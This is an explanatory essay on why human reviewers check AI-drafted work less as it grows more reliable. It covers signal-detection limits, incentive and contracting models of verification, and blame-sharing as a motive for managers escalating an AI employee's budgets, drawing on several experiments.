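If people miss errors because they overestimate the AI, seeing it fail should correct that. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success.

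Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A participant who took the observed success rate at face value and didn't mind risk would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Going from one error to five would have lowered that participant's bid by 20 cents, but it lowered the average bid by only six. Some of this weak response is sensible, because ten diagrams are a small sample and participants had to write their own instructions for the new ones. Participants also trusted the better tools too little. People who respond weakly to evidence will undervalue a good system and overvalue a bad one.

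Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the tool failed on simple diagrams or complex ones. They expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, since a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) starts from a similar hypothesis, that people judge an AI by the features of a task that matter for humans. In Anthis and colleagues' study, bids averaged $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance, but ratings of AI's usefulness fell more after easy failures.

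For a reviewer, the opposite inference is the risky one. Someone who sees an AI write a subtle analysis of next year's costs may assume that it can also copy a headcount correctly, because a person who could do the first could do the second. The diagram experiment measured willingness to use the tool and gave participants no output to check, so it didn't test that assumption directly.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

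Even a reviewer with accurate beliefs and perfect concentration will catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer, because the best threshold for flagging, β*, rises.

Suppose a reviewer has a fixed sensitivity of *d′* = 1.5, the stakes on a wrong entry are five times those on a correct one, and the reviewer always uses the best threshold. In the standard model with two bell curves of equal width, the criterion is the logarithm of β* divided by *d′*. For a budget of 120 entries, this gives:

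| Wrong entries | Share caught | Errors left in | Correct entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77% | 4.5 | 23 |
| 5 | 39% | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The share of errors caught falls sharply, even though the reviewer is as able as before and is making no mistake. But the final budget keeps improving. Comparing the share of errors caught by reviewers of a good drafter and reviewers of a bad one can therefore be misleading about both groups of reviewers.

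Real reviewers also get less practice at recognising errors and learn less about the drafter. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little. A manager who checks one budget in ten will miss most of the evidence that the drafter has got worse.

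### What one more check is worth

The economic explanation needs no lapse of attention. A reviewer keeps checking until the expected personal gain from one more unit of effort equals its cost. In symbols, effort *e* stops rising where

$$p \cdot q'(e) \cdot L = c'(e)$$

Here *p* is the chance that an item contains an error, *q′*(*e*) is the extra chance of catching the error from one more unit of effort, *L* is what the reviewer personally gains by catching it, and *c′*(*e*) is the burden of that extra unit on the reviewer. Lowering *p* or *L* reduces the reviewer's effort.

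Suppose a check takes a reviewer 5 minutes and always finds an error if there is one. If 10% of items are wrong, the reward for catching an error must be worth at least 50 minutes of the reviewer's time, because 0.10 × 50 = 5. If 0.1% are wrong, it must be worth at least 5,000 minutes. If the reward stays at 50 minutes, the reviewer would check everything from a drafter with a 10% error rate and nothing from one with a 0.1% error rate.

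Avoiding blame motivates checking in the same way as a reward. A manager who expects to lose 100 over a missed error will do this check whenever the error rate exceeds 5%. If the manager expects a fifth of the blame to fall on the AI system, the loss drops to 80 and the error rate has to exceed 6.25%. Wiles and colleagues estimated a shift in felt accountability at firms with AI on the organisational chart, which could reduce checking in this way. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) also names existing incentive structures as a cause of people following AI advice when their own judgement would have been better.

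### From manual work to unchecked delegation

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out what a worker who knows all the probabilities would do. The worker chooses *d*, the probability of giving a task to an AI, and *s*, the effort to spend verifying the result. Verification finds an AI error with probability φ(*s*), which rises with effort, but more and more slowly. On finding an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The chance that the task ends in success is

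$$p(d,s) = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\varphi(s)\,p_w$$

where *p_w* and *p_a* are the success rates of the worker and the AI on their own. The first term covers work done by hand and the second covers tasks the AI gets right. The third covers AI errors that the worker finds and then fixes.

The worker's payoff rises with success and falls with failure and effort. For any given level of verification, the payoff is linear in *d*, so the worker does best by delegating either always or never. The remaining options are manual work, delegation without verification, and delegation with verification.

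In Huang and colleagues' default example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure costs 6. The institution has more at stake, with a gain of 14 and a loss of 12, and it bears only 30% of the worker's costs. Suppose that doing the task by hand costs the worker 3. The formulas then give these payoffs:

| Way of working | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
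|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Unverified delegation | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Verified delegation by a good verifier | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |

The worker's choice depends on their skill at verification, which Huang and colleagues call α. The good verifier in the table has an α of 1, catches 56% of the AI's errors and leaves everyone better off. For a worker with an α of 0.1, the benefit of even the first bit of checking is worth only about half the effort, so this worker delegates without checking. The institution's payoff falls from 6.6 to 4.9, below the example's minimum standard of 6.4.

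Three thresholds separate manual work, unverified delegation and verified delegation. The threshold between unverified and verified delegation is the α at which the first bit of checking is just worth the effort, about 0.19 for this worker. The choice between manual work and unverified delegation depends on how quickly the worker does the task. Working by hand raises the success rate by ten percentage points, which is worth 1.4 to the worker, so anyone whose time on the task is worth more than 1.4 would rather delegate without checking.

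At the last threshold, between manual work and verified delegation, a small improvement in a worker's checking skill can make the results worse. A fast worker, whose manual cost is 1, switches to verified delegation when that skill, α, reaches about 0.35. Verification effort then jumps from zero to about 0.75, out of a maximum of 1. The institution's payoff falls slightly, from 7.2 to 7.0, because the worker catches too few of the AI's errors to make up for its lower accuracy.

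A better AI can lead to worse results. For example, if the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a fast worker who is poor at verification switches from manual work to delegating without checking. The worker's success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. The worker switches because delegating saves effort and they bear only part of the loss from a failure, not because they overestimate the AI.

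That loss occurs only if the AI is less accurate than the worker. If the AI is more accurate, unverified delegation raises the success rate, and the remaining question is how much more verification would add. Many reviewers also cannot choose *d*. If the company has already given the budget to an AI, the manager can only decide whether to verify, so only the threshold between unverified and verified delegation matters.

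Huang and colleagues apply the model to one clinician who read chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate depends on a difference of one case, and Huang and colleagues present it as a demonstration of how to fit the model, not as a test of it.

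### The price of vigilance

An employer could respond by paying reviewers more to check. Bastani and Cachon (2025) showed that this becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

Suppose the employer can't observe the reviewer's effort and pays for each item that ends up correct. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who does nothing still collects 90% of the pay. Checking adds only the last 10%, so the employer must pay 50 per correct item to cover a cost of 5 per check. With an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, the rate is 5,000. These rates match the rewards per caught error, but the employer now pays them on nearly every item, almost all of which the AI got right by itself.

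Yin and colleagues show that under any such linear scheme, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. They also consider any payment rule that depends only on whether the final outputs are correct, including bonuses for overall accuracy and random spot checks. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the minimum pay still grows without limit as *p* falls, at least in proportion to log(1/*p*). When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* grows a hundredfold, while log(1/*p*) only triples. A better-designed contract might therefore cost far less than a linear one.

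The theorem does not cover a bounty for each confirmed correction, because the bounty also depends on what the AI got wrong. Whether the employer pays 50 on a tenth of the items or 5,000 on a thousandth, the expected cost is 5 per item. But in the second case a reviewer would check a thousand items, on average, for each payment, and many people would want extra compensation for that risk. If a reviewer values a payment at the square root of its amount, the expected cost of the bounty again grows in proportion to 1/*p*.

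Yin and colleagues' own solution is to plant errors. The employer deliberately corrupts a share ρ of the AI's outputs and pays a bonus *b* for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. The reviewer's effort then satisfies

$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e) = c'(e)$$

where μ(*b*) is the value of the bonus to the reviewer. The AI's own error rate does not appear in the equation. If the employer plants errors in 2% of items, a bonus of 250 covers a check that costs 5, however good the AI becomes. The scheme relies on reviewers being unable to recognise the planted errors, since otherwise they would look only for those.

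Employers may also decide that vigilance is not worth paying for. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists options a rational firm might choose: delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or use a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

### Where the two explanations part

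Both explanations fit the most common observation, that people check reliable systems less. They also fit the finding that Parasuraman and colleagues' participants monitored well when they had no other tasks, since people then have more attention free and give up less by checking. It is harder to explain by incentives why participants watched the alternating routine much better than the constant ones. The alternating routine switched between the same two levels of reliability at which the constant ones stayed, so the value of watching it was similar on average.

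Telling reviewers the AI's true error rate should make them check more if they check too little because they overrate the AI. It won't help if they check too little because someone else bears the losses from errors, and it may even reduce checking among people who had feared the AI was worse. Huang and colleagues' model allows for both causes. In the model, workers who overestimate the AI delegate more than they otherwise would, which adds to the losses that occur even when beliefs are accurate.

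People can also put little effort into a review without trusting the AI highly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, yet put in less effort when the AI was confident. They attributed the underweighting mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement, not to distrust of the AI. A campaign to make such people more sceptical of AI would be misdirected, because they don't trust it too much.

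The cleanest test of incentives would raise the reward for catching an error while leaving the drafts and the reviewers' beliefs unchanged. A reviewer who was saving effort should then catch more errors. One whose attention had drifted might improve only for a while, and one who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, like many of Xu and colleagues' participants, would hardly improve. The study of teachers in Greece instead kept the error the same and changed only the label. The teachers' response points to belief as the cause, unless the label also changed who would be blamed for the error.

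### When checking less is reasonable

Qi and Wang model a worker with limited capacity who can put more effort into each project or take on more projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, the best response to a better AI is to spend less effort on each project, and total output rises. But a worker who overestimates the AI cuts effort by more than its improvement justifies, and over some range a better AI then lowers total output.

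A reviewer who knows the true error rate may still check too little if a missed error costs them less than it costs the firm. Suppose again that a check costs 5 and finds any error, and that a missed error costs the firm 2,000 and the reviewer 100. The firm gains from checking when the error rate is above 0.25%, but the reviewer gains only when it is above 5%. Between those rates, the reviewer skips checks that the firm would want. Below 0.25%, checking every item would waste the firm's money. At an error rate of 0.1%, for example, it makes sense only if a missed error costs more than 5,000. The contracting paradox is therefore most serious where errors are rare and very expensive.

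These calculations treat every item as equally likely to be wrong, which is rarely true of generative AI. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, the longer spans being the dangerous ones. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the bridge's length is made up of long spans, so a person at a random point on the bridge is on a span that averages 6.8 metres. Similarly, a user's tasks fall into the gaps in an AI's knowledge more often than a simple average of the gaps would suggest.

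A user who knows which tasks an AI does reliably can rely on it for those and avoid the others, even if the AI is too risky to use without that knowledge. Gans shows that learning where the AI is reliable can be slow, and a reviewer who has stopped checking doesn't learn it at all. But a finance manager who has found that the AI adds correctly but keeps copying last year's headcount into its drafts can reasonably skip the totals and spend the time checking the staff list.

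## Why would a reviewer escalate more while checking less?

In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, managers whose firms list AI agents on an organisational chart asked for a second reviewer more often and missed more errors when told that ALEX-3 had written the drafts. The first usually looks like caution and the second like carelessness. The group was small, so the combination may be partly due to chance.

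If managers do escalate more while checking less, it may be because they know they checked badly, or because they escalate instead of checking. They may be unsure whether the decision is theirs to make, or miss having a human author to question. They may also want a record that somebody else shared the decision. An employer would welcome escalations from managers who know they checked badly, but would get little from escalations made only for the record.

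### Knowing the check was poor

A manager who realises they only skimmed a budget and asks a colleague to look again is behaving sensibly, and the ticket rule rewarded that. If such behaviour explains the rise in escalation, managers should also have felt less sure of their reviews.

There is little sign that managers escalated more because they felt less confident. Wiles and colleagues asked managers to rate their confidence in signing off from 1 to 5, and the tool group averaged about 3.5. In firms with AI on the chart, the coefficients imply that attributing the drafts to ALEX-3 lowered confidence by about 0.11. In other firms, where escalation did not rise, confidence fell by 0.12. Both changes are well within the margin of error. The managers' requests also did not match their own assessments of their reviews any better than before.

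This doesn't rule out self-doubt, because a five-point scale is coarse and requesting a second review might have made a manager feel more confident.

### Letting someone else do the work

Wiles told HCAMag that managers don't necessarily think the AI employee's work is good, but feel that "it's already not my job." Kropp similarly told Rogelberg that people become lazier because they feel they can shift accountability to the technology. The March draft recommends that firms design escalation to supplement careful checking rather than replace it.

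It is hard to establish that managers deliberately checked less because they could escalate. They answered the escalation question in a survey after the timed review, and the draft does not describe telling them about it beforehand. If they didn't know about the option, they could not have relied on it to save effort. But they may have assumed from experience that somebody else always looks at a budget. Firms that list AI agents on their org chart may also have routines for double-checking those agents' work, and their managers would bring that habit to the experiment.

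Wiles's remark also suggests a different explanation. A manager who thinks of the budget as someone else's job may check it lightly and pass it on for that same reason, rather than using the second review as a substitute for checking. If managers check less because they expect a second review, abolishing that review should make them check more carefully. But if they check less because the work doesn't feel like theirs, they would still check poorly, and no one else would have a chance to find the errors.

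### Who has the final word?

Managers might also escalate because they don't know whose decision it is. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reported on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be held responsible when AI systems go wrong.

Workplaces give AI different kinds of authority. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compared AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. In healthcare, the systems acted as assistants, and clinicians' normal work included evaluating and overriding the output. In the management cases, workers were expected to follow the AI's output and had to justify departing from it. A finance manager who finds an odd headcount in ALEX-3's budget may not know whether they are free to override it or expected to follow it, and asking someone senior is an obvious way to settle the question.

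Uncertainty about authority could explain the extra requests, but it does not easily explain the missed errors. Nobody needs authority to flag a suspicious entry, so an unsure manager should flag as many errors as before and then ask who decides what to do about them.

The experiment also left less room for confusion than many offices do, because the introduction described ALEX-3 as the manager's direct report. In firms with AI on the org chart, the AI-employee framing did not noticeably change how much decision-making authority managers recommended giving the system. Managers in those firms who saw that framing were also about 19 percentage points more likely than the tool group to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, according to Wiles and colleagues' coefficients. Neither question asked who had the final word on the budgets, but the answers don't suggest that managers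 were unsure of their position.

### An author who cannot be questioned

When an employee drafts a budget, the manager can ask where the headcount came from. If the employee remembers copying it from last year's staff list, the manager knows to check everything else that came from that list. An AI system can answer the same question, but it generates the answer when asked, and the answer may not describe how the figure got into the draft. A manager who can't rely on that answer may turn to a colleague instead.

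Human authors also have feelings and reputations. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) argues that delegating to AI is socially easier than delegating to a person because there is no relationship or social standing to protect. Doubting an AI's work may be easier for the same reason. Sending Alex's budget to a second reviewer could embarrass Alex, but a manager doesn't have to worry about embarrassing ALEX-3.

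These are good reasons to escalate machine-written work more often than human work, but they apply equally to an AI tool and an AI employee. A tool's explanations are no more reliable than ALEX-3's, and nobody has to protect its standing either, so these reasons can't explain why managers escalated ALEX-3's drafts more often than the tool's. Across all firms, managers also escalated Alex's drafts about as often as the tool's when escalation was costly. The experiment is a weak test of this idea, though, because none of the managers could question the author, human or AI.

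### A record that someone else shared the decision

A second signature can protect a manager even if the second reviewer finds nothing. In a version of the paper that the blogger Ragnar Heil quoted in November 2026, Wiles and colleagues suggest that asking for another review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone" and may leave the manager with less of the blame. They call the pattern a "hot potato" effect. The March draft similarly described additional review as reallocating "decision authority and accountability", but it didn't mention a record.

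The record explanation is still a conjecture. Wiles and colleagues proposed it to explain their results, but did not vary whether a record existed. The results also need confirming because, according to Heil, the comparison by organisational chart was not the main one they had registered in advance.

A simple model shows when such a record would be worth having. Let *p* be the chance that an error remains in the budget after the manager checks it, and *B* the blame that a sole signatory would face for it. The second reviewer catches the error with probability *q*. If both miss it, the manager bears a share *s* of the blame. Asking places a burden *c* on the manager, which includes time, delay and any awkwardness.

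A manager who signs alone expects blame of *pB*. After escalation, the error survives with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and the manager's expected blame is *p*(1 − *q*)*sB*. Escalating therefore pays if

$$c < pB\,[1-(1-q)s]$$

Suppose *p* is 0.3, *B* is 100, *s* is 0.5 and *c* is 10, and the second reviewer signs without reading, so *q* is zero. Escalating reduces the manager's expected blame by 15 and adds a burden of 10, so the manager is better off escalating even though nobody has caught an error.

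The term in brackets can also be written as *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*), where *q* is the benefit from errors the second reviewer catches and (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*) is the benefit from sharing the blame for errors both people miss. If the second reviewer catches 40% of errors and the other numbers stay the same, escalating saves the manager 21, of which 12 comes from catching errors and 9 from sharing blame. The organisation benefits only from the errors caught.

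The model can also explain why the same manager would check less. If someone else will also sign, the manager's loss from a missed error falls from *B* to (1 − *q*)*sB*, so careful checking is worth less. Less careful checking raises *p*, which makes the second signature more valuable.

To see both effects together, suppose that a careful check costs the manager 14 and leaves a 10% chance of an error, while skimming costs 2 and leaves a 30% chance. The second reviewer again catches nothing. The table gives the manager's total expected cost, adding up blame, checking and the cost of asking:

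| Manager's check | Sign alone | Escalate, keeping half the blame | Escalate, keeping 30% of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 24 | 29 | 27 |
| Skim | 32 | 27 | 21 |

If a second signature would still leave the manager with half the blame, the manager's best option is to check carefully and sign alone. If the manager's share of the blame falls to 30%, skimming and escalating becomes the better option, and the chance of an error in the final budget rises from 10% to 30%.

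The manager would make the same choice if the second reviewer caught 40% of errors and left the manager with half the blame for the rest, because 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.3. The organisation would then face an 18% chance of an error. A colleague who merely takes more of the blame can therefore be as useful to the manager as one who reads the budget.

The record explanation is attractive because one motive accounts for both more escalation and less checking. But it explains the reduced checking only if managers already expect a second signature while they are reviewing, which is the same timing problem that deliberate substitution has.

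### Does blame-sharing fit the managers' answers?

The managers' answers about accountability count against the simplest version of the record explanation. In firms with AI on the chart, the AI-employee framing reduced the share of accountability managers assigned themselves from 51 points to about 42. If they feel less responsible for the work, *B* should fall, and they should have less reason to want a record.

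Applying the same proportional fall to the example lowers *B* from 100 to about 82, and the benefit of escalating from 15 to about 12. The managers also missed a larger share of errors, 70% instead of 63%, which raises the benefit. But raising *p* in proportion, from 0.30 to about 0.33, brings the benefit back up only to about 13.7. On these numbers, escalation should have become slightly less attractive, yet the escalation rate rose by an estimated 22 percentage points.

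One possible explanation is the accountability wedge, the gap between felt and enforceable blame. Asked "Who do you hold accountable for these documents?", a manager could assign more than a quarter of the accountability to ALEX-3 and still expect the chief financial officer to hold a human responsible. If managers check work according to how responsible they feel, but escalate it to protect themselves from enforceable blame, they could well check less and escalate more.

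This reply helps but is incomplete. A manager who drafts a budget with an AI tool has nobody else to blame either, so enforceable blame should be about the same for the tool and for ALEX-3. With *B* back at 100 and *p* at 0.33, the benefit of escalating rises only from 15 to about 16.7. That might persuade managers who were already close to asking, but it would be surprising if it persuaded 22% of managers.

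A larger effect would require a second signature to protect the manager more when the author is an AI employee. This is possible because a manager who wrote the budget with a tool is its author, and a colleague's signature may do little to change that. When ALEX-3 is the author, the manager is only one of the people who approved the budget. In an invented example, if *s* were 0.9 for the tool and 0.5 for ALEX-3, the benefit of escalating would rise from 3 to 15, all else equal, and a manager who needed a benefit of at least 10 to escalate would escalate only ALEX-3's work. Wiles and colleagues did not measure how much blame managers expected a second signature to remove.

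Some managers who don't feel responsible for an AI's mistakes may also believe that they can't be held responsible for them. When Wiles and colleagues asked one manager whose fault an AI's mistake would be, the manager said that the company would not penalise the AI, "but it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." A manager who believes this has little need for a record.

The payoff in the experiment makes the motive even harder to identify. Requesting another review affected only the participant's tickets. No colleague or superior would see a record of the request, and the company was imaginary, so nobody would be blamed later for an error in its budget. In the model's terms, *B* was zero. Managers may have answered as they would at work, but the experiment can't show whether they were following a habit of protecting themselves from blame or some other habit. The wording may also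 have encouraged requests, since it promised a "good job recognizing uncertainty!" along with the tickets to those who escalated a poor review.

The model does fit the finding that nearly everyone asked when no tickets were at stake, since anyone even slightly worried about blame should then ask. But in firms without AI on the chart, the AI-employee framing lowered these requests by about four percentage points compared with the tool framing.

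### Protecting oneself in other settings

There is better evidence that people make decisions to protect themselves from blame, although none of it concerns escalating AI-written documents. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019), in *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), call a decision defensive when a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but chooses another because it protects them better if something goes wrong. They surveyed 950 managers in a public administration, who on average described about a quarter of their most important decisions as defensive.

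By this definition, escalation is defensive only if the manager thinks that signing alone would be better for the organisation. Asking a colleague who will sign without reading is clearly defensive, but asking because the budget looks wrong is not. The survey shows that self-protection is common enough to take seriously, but we can't use it to estimate how many escalations are defensive, because it relied on managers' own accounts and covered important decisions of all kinds.

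*Passing the Buck* (Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham, 2016) examines a behavior closer to escalation, which is handing a choice to someone else. In the experiments, people were more likely to do this when the choice would affect other people, particularly when the options were unappealing. The researchers traced this to a wish to avoid responsibility and blame. Reviewing a flawed budget meets both conditions, because the errors will affect colleagues and neither approving nor rejecting it is pleasant.

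But delegating a choice offers more protection from blame than escalating a review, because someone who delegates gives the decision away, while a manager who asks for a second review usually still signs. In the model, delegation brings *s* closer to zero. The wish to avoid blame could therefore be strong enough to make people delegate a choice but too weak to make them seek a second signature.

The best evidence on records comes from a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026). In it, 450 freelancers hired through the online marketplace Upwork categorised images with the help of AI recommendations. Each worker gave an initial answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch. An HR specialist evaluated the workers, and 30% of them would be invited back at double the pay.

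Almog randomly varied what the evaluator could see. For some workers, the evaluator saw only the percentage of correct final answers. For others, the evaluator also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's recommendation. All the workers knew what the evaluator would see and that the evaluator had instructions to judge them on their expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator couldn't see them switch, and in 26.2% when the evaluator could. Accuracy was also lower under observation, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%, because workers gave up correct answers to look less dependent on the AI. Observed workers spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at choosing when to follow the AI.

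The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. At the end of the job, they chose which trait the employer should mention in public feedback on their profile: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also disclose whether their use of AI was above or below average, the share who chose confidence more than doubled. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their strong track record did not reduce the effect.

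The fear was reasonable. When Almog rehired workers to rate one another, the workers treated three additional switches to the AI's answer as slightly worse than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended only on the accuracy of the worker they were eventually paired with.

This supports the idea that people will sacrifice accuracy for a better-looking record. But it doesn't show that visible records make people escalate more, because a request for a second review is also visible and can also suggest a lack of confidence. In the model, visibility lowers *s*, because others can see that the decision was shared, but it may raise *c*, because asking looks weak. A manager might then escalate less when the boss is watching. Relying on a colleague may look more respectable than relying on an AI, though Almog did not test that.

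Research on mock jurors suggests that a record can also increase blame. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 72.9% sided with the patient when an AI system had flagged the bleed, 56.3% when no AI was involved, and 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. The corresponding figures for the lung cancer case were 78.7%, 65.2% and 63.5%.

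An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection. The share of jurors who sided with the patient was six percentage points lower than with no AI in one case and two points lower in the other, and both differences could be due to chance. If those shares are used as a measure of blame, *s* would be about 0.9 or higher. A human colleague might take more of the blame than the AI did, because a patient can sue a colleague and an employer can dismiss one. The comparisons did not include a second radiologist, so they cannot show how much more.

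An ignored warning clearly harmed the radiologist. A second reviewer therefore protects the finance manager only if the reviewer agrees or the manager acts on the objections. If the reviewer questions the headcount and the manager signs anyway, the file contains proof that the manager was warned. The manager could then face more blame than a sole signatory who never noticed the problem, which would make *s* greater than 1.

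### Separating the explanations

A test of the record explanation needs real consequences and a record that somebody will read. Adapting Almog's design, an employer could hire finance managers to review budgets with planted errors. An evaluator would see which errors reached the final version and then decide who gets further work. Reviewers could pay a small fee for a second signature.

The most informative version would use a second signatory who doesn't read the budgets, and would tell the reviewers so, which sets *q* to zero. The evaluator would see both signatures for half the reviewers and only the reviewer's own for the rest. A hidden second signature could neither catch an error nor share the blame, so nobody who understood the rules would have a practical reason to pay for it. If many more people paid when the signature was visible, they would be paying to share the blame.

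Asking for a second signature can look weak, so some reviewers should also have a version in which the evaluator sees the signature but can't tell whether the reviewer asked for it. The company could add second signatures to some other budgets at random, so that a signature wouldn't reveal a request. If reviewers then made more requests, it would mean that embarrassment had kept some of them from asking, even though they wanted protection from blame.

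The same job could test the other explanations by changing one thing at a time. In these versions, the second reviewer should read the budgets, since otherwise the first reviewer would have little reason to ask for a second.

| Possible reason for escalating | What to change | Expected result if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer knows the check was poor | Tell reviewers their true recall before they decide | Requests follow the scores, and the author's label stops mattering |
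| Escalation replaces effort | Announce the second review before the check, or reveal it afterwards | Reviewers catch fewer errors only when they know in advance |
| Authority is unclear | State who has the final word | Requests fall, but recall stays the same |
| The author can't be questioned | Let some reviewers put questions to a human author | Requests fall among those who can ask |
| The reviewer wants a record | Show or hide a second signature that catches nothing | Requests rise when the evaluator can see it |

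To explain the original result, any of these effects would also have to be stronger for an AI employee than for an AI tool. The experiment would need to recruit managers from firms that already list AI on a chart, and describe the author as an AI employee to some and as an AI tool to others. Combining each description with a visible or hidden signature makes four groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the signature's effects under the two descriptions, at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need nearly 800 managers per group. A 22-point difference would take about 160 per group, or roughly 650 in all, more than three times as many as Wiles and colleagues had from such firms.

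## How does answering for an AI's work differ from answering for a subordinate's?

If Alex, the human employee in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, had really drafted a faulty budget, Alex could have answered for making the errors and the manager for approving them. If the AI, ALEX-3, had drafted it, only the manager could have lost a bonus. Managers should therefore get more of the blame when an AI drafts the work, and have a stronger reason to check it. Whether they do depends on how much blame a human subordinate actually takes off a manager, and on whether people treat an AI as if it could share the blame too.

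### Handing blame to another person

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame by how much money one player took from others. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. One player, the chooser, could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the chooser and a second player and 1 each for two receivers. The chooser could also hand the decision to the second player, who then had to make it. Afterward, one receiver could give up a point to take up to seven from the other players. In a separate version, the chooser could delegate only to a die, which picked the unfair split 40% of the time, as often as second players had.

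| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the chooser | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser picked it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The chooser delegated and the second player picked it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The chooser delegated and the die picked it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person reduced the chooser's punishment by about 69%. Delegating to a die reduced it by about 36% from the 4.64 points that choosers in that version lost when they made the unfair choice themselves. An AI resembles the die because nobody can punish it, but it also appears to make a decision, as the person did.

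Choosers seem to have understood the advantage: 56% delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when receivers could not. Delegating earned choosers an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair choice and 4.73 for the unfair one. Receivers kept sparing choosers who delegated even over ten rounds, which gave them plenty of time to notice the tactic.

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign responsibility according to how much each player's move raised the chance of the bad outcome. In the main version of their experiment, 6 of 36 choosers picked the unfair split and 20 delegated the choice to a second player, 8 of whom picked the unfair split. The chance of an unfair split was 14/36, or 39%, before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 40%, and a second player who picked the unfair split raised it to 100%. By this measure, a chooser who delegated bears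 only about 2% of the responsibility for that outcome.

The chooser received about 25% of the two players' total punishment. Receivers may have misjudged the frequencies, but Bartling and Fischbacher also point out that a chooser who delegates gives up the chance to guarantee a fair result. A finance manager is even more open to blame, because he or she sees the draft and can correct it before it becomes final. A subordinate therefore probably takes less blame off a manager than the second player took off the chooser.

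The game also concerned deliberate unfairness, while most errors in a budget are honest mistakes. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) studied mistakes in an experiment where 149 people in Germany solved logic puzzles that determined another person's pay. Each participant could use their own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other, and the researchers matched the algorithm's accuracy to that of the people in the room. The person affected could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

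In the human group, evaluators still gave an average of €0.73 to people who had failed with their own answers and €0.83 to people whose delegate had failed. In the machine group, the averages were €0.85 and €1.30. Only the difference in the machine group was statistically significant, and Feier and colleagues concluded that people can shift blame for a failure to a machine but not to another person.

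That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Failing through a delegate instead of in person was worth 44 cents with a machine and 10 cents with a human, but the researchers tested each gain separately and did not compare the two. The difference has a p-value of about 0.2, estimated from their published p-values, so it could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that a human delegate takes much of the blame for a deliberate wrong and perhaps very little for an honest mistake. If so, Alex would not have shielded the manager much from blame for a wrong headcount, and replacing Alex with ALEX-3 removes less protection than it first seems to.

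### What else a subordinate provides

A human subordinate shares the oversight of a task as well as the blame. *When AI works, employees worry* describes the difference as a paradox of delegation. A person who takes on a task also takes on part of the responsibility for monitoring and adjusting it, but an employee who gives the task to an AI hands over only the execution, and so does less of the work but still has to worry about it.

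Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies Bovens's parts of accountability (explanation, discussion and sanction) to AI. Kun adds a further step, updating the agent, because accountability is meant to improve future behaviour and punishment is only a means to that.

A manager can still partly explain how work was done when an AI did it. The AI's account of its own figures may be wrong, but a company can make up for some of this by keeping a record of the files and instructions the AI received. That record may be more reliable than a subordinate's memory of what happened three months ago.

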